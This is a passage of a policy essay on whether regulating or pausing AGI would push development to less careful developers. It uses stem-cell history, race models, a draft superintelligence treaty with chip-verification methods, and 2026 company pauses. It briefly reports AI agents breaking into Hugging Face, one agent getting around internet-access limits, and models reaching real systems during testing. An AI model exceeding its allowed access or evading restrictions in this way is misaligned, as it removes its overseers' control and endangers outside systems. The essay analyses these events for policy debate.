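Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH concluded that it did not cover planned work with bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a decision that has been disputed ever since. The American grant for this project began before the pause, so it is not an example of displacement. But it does show how much can depend on a definition, which suggests that any rule based on whether a model is "dangerous" or "general" would have similar problems.

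### Stem cells: displacement measured

Unlike the cases above, the American limits on embryonic stem cells come with a good measurement of how much work moved. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and they are controversial because obtaining a new line of them destroys an embryo two to four days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. He did not restrict private or state money.

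Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after discoveries in the United States, but the policy affected only stem cells. The economists counted how many papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference each year. If American authors kept up with foreign ones in RNA interference but fell behind in stem cells, the policy was the likely cause. For example, suppose Americans and foreigners had published equally often in both fields before 2001. If after that they stayed level in RNA interference, but Americans published only 41 stem-cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, the American shortfall would be 59%.

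That shortfall was the estimate for 2002 and 2003. It was 29% for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading American universities lost about a third of their output on average but had almost completely recovered by the end of the period. Harvard, for instance, opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years and kept this research physically separate from government-funded work. Other American institutions lost 46% of their output and recovered only in part. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners dropped in 2001 but held up after that.

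Furman and colleagues also found a shortfall of 51% in 2001, which is a reason for caution because Bush announced his policy only that August and research usually takes six months to a year to reach print. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which they say may also explain some of the later drop. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison, the American gap appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They think this comparison is worse because scientists could easily switch from one kind of stem cell to another.

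*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found an early lag and then a recovery. Only 42 of the 1,847 stem-cell papers in the 2015 count appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so a slump in those years hardly affects the total.

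The research did move, though. Several states funded it, providing $250 million in 2007 alone, and California came to produce 30% of American publications in the field. American scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in which researchers in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as their chance to enter the field. The restrictions had the most effect on the creation of new cell lines, which they directly targeted and where the American share fell.

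By contrast, countries that restricted the research by law, or where prevailing norms discouraged it, together produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. Germany produced 4% of the stem cell papers and 7% of those on RNA interference. A law can therefore hold back research at home for a decade while it continues elsewhere, which roughly matches premise 2 of the displacement argument.

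It is less clear that the work went to careless people. Britain, one of the main beneficiaries, requires a licence for research on human embryos. South Korea also gained, but Hwang Woo-suk faked his celebrated results there and used eggs from junior members of his own team. Shinya Yamanaka, working in Kyoto under restrictive Japanese rules, found a way to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. The rules may have encouraged him to look for it, though such a valuable discovery would have attracted researchers anyway.

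### When restraint lasted

| Technology | Who could build it | Value to them | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One state, later dozens | High, lower with a strong ally | High | Slower spread, no prevention |
| Biological weapons | Most industrial states | Low for nuclear powers | Low | Many stopped, one hid its work |
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of laboratories | High | High within the field | Short delay, reshaping |
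| Human cloning | Specialised laboratories and clinics | Very low | Low before a birth | Prevention so far |
| Edited embryos | Many laboratories | Low so far | Low before a birth | One known breach, delay |
| CFCs | A few dozen companies | High until substitutes came | High | Near-complete phase-out |
| Gain-of-function research | A few laboratories | Mostly scientific | Fairly high | Delay, reshaping |
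| Embryonic stem cells | Many laboratories | High | High | Displacement, American recovery |

Whether restraint lasted seems to have depended most on how valuable the technology was. Hardly any country needed human clones, so the ban held without much policing. Where the technology was valuable, restraint lasted only if outsiders could see violations and a few parties controlled something essential, as with fissile material and CFCs. It also helped if the countries or companies that held back got something in return, such as an ally's protection or a substitute to sell.

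Work continued in secret when a state valued it and nobody could check, as in the Soviet Union. It moved elsewhere when a rule covered only one country or one source of money, as with stem cells. In both cases, some people still thought the work was worth doing.

A visible disaster can help people agree. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation for students of AI policy, notes that the world saw what nuclear weapons did to cities before debating how to control them, and that future technologies may give no such warning. The ozone hole also helped people agree. But Asilomar took place before any accident, and even Hiroshima was not enough to get the 1946 plan adopted. Visible harm seems to make radical proposals easier to discuss without making rivals trust one another.

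Eight cases are too few to separate these conditions, and they are not a fair sample because people rarely write histories of technologies abandoned early. In 1954, for example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. Nobody built it, and few people have heard of it. Suppose people tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with 60. If historians remembered 5 of the successes and 30 of the 40 failures, the recorded success rate would be 14% instead of 60%.

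The record can also make restraint look more successful than it was. Until 1989 the Biological Weapons Convention looked far more effective than it was, and other secret programmes may remain undiscovered. People also tend to list cases that support their own view, as when technological determinists cite the atomic bomb and advocates of a ban cite CFCs. The cases are therefore better evidence of how restraint works or fails than of how often it works.

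### How AGI compares

Restraint was easiest when the technology had relatively little value, as with human cloning, but AGI is far more valuable. Limits on public funding had some effect on stem cell and gain-of-function research, but they would barely affect frontier AI developers, because private investors pay for most of their work.

CFCs offer a more useful precedent, since they were valuable too. The specialised tools that Aguirre wants to allow might be the equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. But refrigerators that used the substitutes still kept food cold. Tools that cannot act on their own would be designed to do less than AGI, so their makers would always have a reason to add the missing abilities.

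Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its physical requirements. Training depends on scarce chips and huge data centres, much as a bomb depends on fissile material and enrichment plants. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor. They are less confident that secret data centres could be found, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

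Chips differ from nuclear materials in what a fixed amount can do. Physics limits how far clever design can reduce the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, but better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given AI capability, so the same stock of chips becomes more dangerous over time. A stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can also be copied, so a thief can run as many copies as his hardware allows and pass the model on to others. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", which makes it harder for rivals to judge who is ahead.

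The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is that legitimate and forbidden work look alike, and a ban on AGI would also have this weakness. From outside, a data centre training a banned model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption would let inspectors reliably tell the two apart if a government were trying to deceive them. Inspectors would need to go inside, a kind of access that the Soviet Union refused in 1946 and the United States resisted in 2001.

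The amount of cheating the world could survive matters as much as the amount it could detect. The ozone treaty survived years of illegal production, and non-proliferation has survived nine nuclear states. If AGI is only as dangerous as nuclear weapons, a regime that limited it to a few cautious owners for several decades would be a considerable success. But if a single badly built AGI could take away everyone's say over the future, the only past regime strict enough would have been the ban on human cloning, which few people have ever wanted to break.

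For now, AGI projects need large data centres, which makes them nearly as visible as nuclear programmes. If training comes to need so little hardware that it fits into ordinary buildings, they will be harder to detect, as the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat was. An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify, but governments would have to reach it before most of them had seen the kind of harm that led them to negotiate over nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

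## Whether regulation moves development to less careful hands

Displaced work becomes more dangerous only if the people who take it over are less careful. When American limits pushed stem cell research abroad, some of it went to Britain, which licenses such work strictly. Premises 3 and 4 of the displacement argument are that rules hold back careful developers and leave AGI to careless ones. This assumes that every developer is either careful or careless and won't change.

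### What makes a developer careful

People can judge a developer by its stated policy, by its conduct or by what outsiders find when they check. Policies are easy to compare but easy to change. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

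Developers' conduct doesn't neatly separate the careful from the careless either. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models reach real computer systems during testing. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to human error, because testers had mistakenly given the models internet access. A company that reports such incidents may also seem less careful than one that never checks for them. Outside assessments should reveal more, but when METR assessed Anthropic, the public saw little of the best evidence.

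Anthropic's change of policy suggests that how careful a developer is depends partly on its position in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how this could happen. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to one another. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

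Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ on average. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

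With µ and e (the hostility between teams) both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the hostility lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. In this model, the same teams take more or fewer precautions as the race changes, and none is careless by nature.

The model partly contradicts premise 4. If a law drove one of the five hostile teams out of the race, the risk would fall from 80% to 75%, because the other four would have less reason to cut corners. But the model's teams are all alike, whereas a real developer that left might have been unusually careful. A law requiring complete safety would reduce the risk to zero if it bound all five teams, but would achieve little if it bound only one, since that team would almost never win.

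In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster can rise from 50% to 67% when two hostile teams can see each other's capability. The leader then takes precautions in proportion to its lead, much as Anthropic's new policy allows. Laws that make companies disclose their progress might therefore do some harm, though Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

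### When rules improve on the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when rules would lead to better results than competition alone. In the basic version of their model, two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize, which goes to the first to finish or is shared if they tie. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff at every step. Unsafe developers skip these and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. Each step also brings a small benefit, which unsafe developers lose if an inspector catches them. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing better.

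If the prize is large and close, the small costs and benefits hardly matter. Two developers get half the prize each whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe ones get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, we can compare the two strategies by adding what each earns against a safe developer to what it earns against an unsafe one. The total is ½ + 0 for a safe developer and s(1 − p)(1 + ½) for an unsafe one. Safety spreads only if the safe developer's total is larger, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

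If cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful out of self-interest and need no law. Below 33%, both developers do better by skipping precautions, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. Between the thresholds, both would do better if both were careful, but competition makes them careless, so regulation helps. If cutting corners makes developers only 1.1 times as fast, this middle range widens to 9% to 70%.

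In a long race, the benefits developers gain along the way matter more than the prize for winning, and careful developers often do well without a regulator. Han and colleagues even find cases where governments should encourage more risk-taking.

That advice depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, only the unsafe developer suffers, and Han and colleagues report similar results when the competitors share the loss. But an AGI disaster could kill people who never entered the race. If the harm to everyone else were nine times the value of the prize, and s were still 1.5, carelessness would be better overall only if 1.5 × (1 − p − 9p) exceeded 1. The lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%, so very few races to AGI would be safe enough to leave alone.

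Inspections can also fail in the model. In one short race with a 60% risk, carelessness still dominates even though the inspector catches unsafe developers half the time. A developer that is caught loses only the benefit of one step and keeps its chance at the prize. Fines that are small compared with the value of AGI would fail for the same reason.

Neither model includes borders or secret laboratories. Both suggest that rules can make developers more careful if the rules apply to everyone, but premises 3 and 4 are about developers the rules don't reach.

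### Careful people leave the field

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, worried in 2023 about rules with so many loopholes that compliance would be voluntary in practice. People who take the risks seriously might then stop developing AI, while those who don't would race ahead. The field would lose the people most likely to work on protective measures.

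Regulation could move development to less careful hands within a single company. If the engineers who worry most about safety resign because they think their work violates the spirit of the law, the company can stay at the frontier with a less careful staff.

Regulation moves development to less careful hands when it is weakly enforced. A company with thousands of employees, large data centres and investors can't easily ignore a law that inspectors enforce. Such a law might even keep careful people in the field, because they could insist on precautions without falling behind domestic rivals.

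### Work crosses borders

In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that if the United States and some of its allies paused AI development, the researchers least concerned about safety would join laboratories elsewhere. Many could work remotely without moving. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent hardware abroad, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead during the pause. Hanson said in 2026 that the number of countries and organisations able to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast.

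Economists have looked for a similar effect among factories, which might move to "pollution havens" with weaker environmental rules. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. Like Abiri's own argument, this finding is more reassuring about safety tests than about a halt.

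Strict rules can also spread. The European market is so large that companies often follow EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, put the EU's required charging socket on new iPhones worldwide. Companies also threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if the rules were too strict, but it still serves European customers.

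The Brussels effect gives Europe influence over companies that want to sell there, but a laboratory building AGI for its own government doesn't need European customers. Other large countries can also press for weaker rules, as Abiri describes the United States doing with its allies.

In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic objected that a national pause could be a stop-gap until a stronger international agreement replaced it. The reply was that this is the same as a temporary pause by some countries. But a stop-gap comes with a plan for getting other countries to join, even if the two may look the same at first. It works if they join before the pausing country loses its lead, so its success depends as much on diplomacy as on the speed of AI research.

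Karnofsky takes seriously the risk that regulation will move development to less careful developers, but he thinks even a national halt might help. He would probably welcome an American law against training runs larger than the biggest so far, if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could put limits on the risks. He would accept weak enforcement at first, because the law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He would oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. He holds both views with little confidence.

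### Work becomes secret or military

A government that stops civilian development may exempt its own security agencies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, fears that AI work would then move from companies to the military. He expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. AI could also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

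Legislators could refuse such an exemption, but a government that believes it is in a race will probably want one. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

Developing AI in secret is tempting because AI is useful even if nobody else knows about it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online dialogue from 2026, contrasts AI with weapons of mass destruction, which have few everyday uses and deter enemies only if the enemies know about them. A government could use a secret AI every day to plan, write software or analyse intelligence. The dialogue's opponent of a pause guesses that someone would break any limit on training within three or four years, and that serious regulation would scatter computing power across the black market.

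No calculation is given for the guess. A secret project would also have no public customers and few outside investors, and would struggle to recruit, so it would probably be slower than the companies it replaced. But it would have no independent evaluators and no journalists asking questions, so outsiders would have fewer chances to catch mistakes, even if its staff were as careful as Anthropic's.

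Londoño argues that a pause would let attackers catch up technologically with the people who defend computer systems. He wants defenders to have the strongest models because attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour. But a pause on training would leave defenders with the models they already have, and their lead would shrink only as fast as attackers could get better models elsewhere. His objection is therefore strongest against a pause that covers only a few companies.

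### What a pause leaves running

Rules also redirect work within the country that imposes them. Belrose expected companies to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models that have fewer parameters but use them more efficiently. Karnofsky pointed out that a ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve existing models after training, develop better algorithms and buy more chips. Some machine-learning engineers say they have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so a pause might let them catch up on making models more efficient.

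Once the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. With better algorithms, a similar jump would take much less time. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, algorithms would be 9 times as efficient after a two-year pause, and a dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much computing power, which together give roughly 16 times as much effective compute per dollar.

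Without the pause, however, developers would have had the same chips by then and probably better algorithms, so the jump would bring AI back towards the level it would have reached anyway. Such a sudden jump is dangerous because developers would skip the intermediate models in which they might have noticed a problem, and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

A government could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this well. It could also restrict chip production and research on algorithms, as Karnofsky would in his ideal worldwide pause. These restrictions would be more expensive, and voters might object to the damage to companies such as Nvidia. A pause without them is easier to pass but leads to more sudden progress later.

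### Paperwork crowds out safety work

Bostrom warns that a badly designed law could produce "safety theater", in which companies meet formal requirements and slow down useful applications without reducing the serious risks. Belrose feared that safety research would need government approval, because the same research can also make models more capable, and that good researchers might spend months waiting for permission.

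Abiri replies that companies often find clear rules helpful, because uncertainty about their legal liability holds them back more than the rules do. Both can be right about different rules. Requiring companies to file long reports that nobody reads would take time from safety work, while requiring them to have outsiders test a model would lead to more safety work.

Routine procedures also catch careless mistakes. One participant in a discussion of Hanson's views expected nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish errors that companies could avoid if they hurried less. Hanson answered that this sounded like a reason to regulate anything. The reason is stronger, though, when an error could harm people everywhere. Londoño cites the accidental internet access as an argument against a pause, and he has a point that better testing would have prevented it. But a compulsory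 checklist might have prevented it too, so the same incidents also support some regulation.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom wants developers to move quickly towards AGI and perhaps pause briefly just before they deploy it. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. In his models, the best pause often lasts a few months or years.

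He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that it was unclear in 2026 who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

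Belrose also argued against pausing early. In 2023 she thought a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered already well aligned. She pointed to the years before large language models, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, achieved very little. This argument is somewhat weaker now because researchers have far more capable models to study, and those models have already produced new failures, such as the break-ins, before AGI.

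Grace argued in 2026 for pausing AI development as soon as possible. She says governments and companies need time to act, and AI will keep improving while they do, so if they wait until everyone agrees that a model is dangerous, it may be too late. In her view, people who want to wait are assuming they can stop at exactly the right moment. She also disputes the idea that society has a limited willingness to pause and should save it for later. She argues that the first pause would create the institutions for the next one and show the public that governments can control the direction of a technology.

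An early pause in AI research might make people less willing to accept a later one, as happened with many people who had lived through pandemic restrictions once. Supporters of a pause answer that stopping AI research would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown did. That is probably true of a short pause, though less so if the economy had come to depend on each new generation of AI. Karnofsky's fear of "crying wolf" is harder to dismiss, because if an early pause ended with nothing to show for it, opponents would cite it whenever anyone proposed another.

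The case for an early pause is stronger for a pause by treaty than for one by a single company, because a company can stop a training run within days, while governments may need years to negotiate and set up inspections. Even someone who agrees with Bostrom about the best moment to stop therefore has a reason to start negotiations well before then.

Hanson doubts that a pause at any time would achieve much, because he sees little reason to think people are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI. In Bostrom's models, very slow safety progress is a reason to launch sooner, since people gain little by waiting. But if the risk is also extremely high, the best choice in the models is never to launch. Hanson can avoid that conclusion because he thinks AIs are unlikely to kill everyone soon. He would also see great value in a successful AI civilisation without humans. Readers who disagree with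 him on either point have much less reason to accept his view of pauses.

### A break-even calculation

How much displacement a rule can cause before it does more harm than good depends on how much riskier careless developers are than careful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer builds AGI first and 30% if a careless one does. Without the rule, there is a 70% chance that a careful developer is first. The total risk without the rule is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%.

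Now suppose a rule slows careful developers so much that they build AGI first only 30% of the time. If someone still builds AGI, the risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%. But the rule may also prevent AGI altogether, with probability z. The risk under the rule is therefore (1 − z) × 24%, which is below 16% only if z is above one third. The table shows how this threshold changes with the amount of displacement.

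| How often careful developers come first under the rule | Risk if someone builds AGI | Chance of prevention at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 24% | 33% |
| 0% | 30% | 47% |

If careful and careless developers are equally dangerous, as they would be if nobody knew how to align AGI, any chance of preventing it makes the rule worthwhile. If careful developers could reduce their own risk to 1%, a rule that lowered their chance of building AGI first from 70% to 30% would need more than a 50% chance of preventing AGI to be worthwhile.

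The calculation leaves out the safety gained from delay and the benefits lost to it. Delay alone can be enough to justify a rule. If the extra time let researchers reduce both risks by a third, the 24% would fall to 16%, and the rule would break even without any chance of prevention.

The lost benefits are a reason against the rule. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. By that standard, preventing AGI would leave people now alive worse off in every row of the table.

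Bostrom's standard ignores everyone not yet born, who would lose everything if humanity died out. It also weighs longer lives for some people on the same scale as the death of everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. But anyone who wants to prevent AGI permanently still has to explain why the benefits he describes are worth giving up.

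### The company pauses of 2026

Some AI companies paused part of their work in 2026. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that Sam Altman confirmed a pause and said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted most work on its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access.

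Rivals continued to release models. In August, Meta published an open-weight model, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI reported its second pause.

These releases are poor evidence of displacement. A new model takes months to prepare, so the August releases were probably well under way before OpenAI paused anything. They also don't show that staff, customers or computing power moved to less careful companies. A pause of a few weeks evidently didn't stop OpenAI from competing, since it began to release its own new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and had another ready by November.

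Voluntary pauses are also weak evidence of how much development a binding law would displace. A company that pauses by choice leaves all its rivals free to continue, while a law would stop at least those in the same country, so voluntary pauses should overstate displacement. But a company can also choose which work to stop and resume it before it falls far behind. A legal halt that lasted for years would give foreign rivals far more time to take over, so short voluntary pauses could understate displacement.

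Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other laboratories verifiably did the same. If it followed through, a rule that also bound its rivals would make at least one developer more careful. American law could assure Anthropic that OpenAI and Google would slow down too, but not that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, would.

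## What a prohibition would need in order to hold

A rule that slowed DeepSeek as well as Anthropic would need the Chinese government to enforce it, and China would want proof that the United States was enforcing it too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty meant to meet both needs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

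### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow the two leading AI powers, partly because countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips.

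An Executive Council, at first with only these two members, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and checks how people use them. The Council would act only by consensus and would have to approve any challenge inspection (a visit to a site where one side suspects cheating). As drafted, this apparently lets either country block an inspection of its own laboratories. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting each government use its own satellites and intelligence services to watch the other. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious, but it would not prove cheating.

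### What each limit is for

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The main limit is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek's R1 again, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The last row addresses a gap Karnofsky noticed in simpler bans, which would let companies keep improving their existing models.

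The treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it treats any unapproved training run above the limits as an attempt to build one, whatever the developer intended. So inspectors would not have to recognise a superintelligence.

The rules on chips are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations.

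The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of registering only the new ones because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips is just as dangerous whether it makes up 1% or 10% of the world's supply.

The most controversial part of the treaty would ban research towards more capable general AI, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Without this ban, better algorithms would let developers train more capable AI without exceeding the training limits. Some improvements are sudden and large. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and a method unrelated to present ones might need far less hardware.

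Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Research would still be harder to police than chips, because nobody can inspect a researcher's thoughts. But researchers usually need large experiments to test an idea, and inspectors would be monitoring the chips used to run them.

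Countries that refused to join would first face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. The treaty includes a process for settling disputes, so that members don't reach this point over a misunderstanding.

The draft is weakest on models that already exist. It leaves people free to use them, on the assumption that none can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could do that work, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI was already doing a good part of this work by late 2026. A treaty signed now would probably need some of those more invasive measures.

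### What inspectors could check

Governments could begin checking each other with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also interview staff. This takes no new technology, but each government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

Chips that reported their own location would make many inspection visits unnecessary. A chip could answer messages from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a message goes there and back within four thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Manufacturers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such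 methods were still at an early stage.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is for a data centre to keep a register of its work and show that too little computing time is left for a banned training run. A data centre with 1,000 H100s, which can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a month at full speed, would have to account for at least 61% of that capacity to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations in that month. With 100,000 H100s, the figure is 99.6%. Inspectors could test the register by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but Scher and Thiergart think such a centre would be very hard to set up.

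A more promising method limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. Groups that share a training run must constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections is about two trillion bytes, while a page of text is a few thousand. A connection that carried a million bytes a second could deliver hundreds of pages every second but would need more than three weeks to send one set of corrections. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose such a limit with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code.

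Other methods need more development. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could record what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Governments might also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone break the treaty. That would probably take a few years for models like today's, and for much more capable ones it might be as hard as alignment.

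Most methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, but they think physical access can often replace the missing technology. Governments that want a treaty soon would have to accept many inspectors. If they wait for less intrusive methods, they will have more chips to find, and more capable models will be in circulation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

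The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

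People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. In the model by Han and colleagues, inspections could fail because a developer that was caught kept its chance at the prize. Dissolution would remove that chance, at least for companies that American courts can reach.

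For everyone else, the bill directs the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose imposing a compulsory pause in America before such an agreement exists. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, a pause by the United States alone would give its diplomats very little time before a Chinese company caught up. That is a good reason to negotiate before the pause begins, though passing the law first might convince China that the United States was serious.

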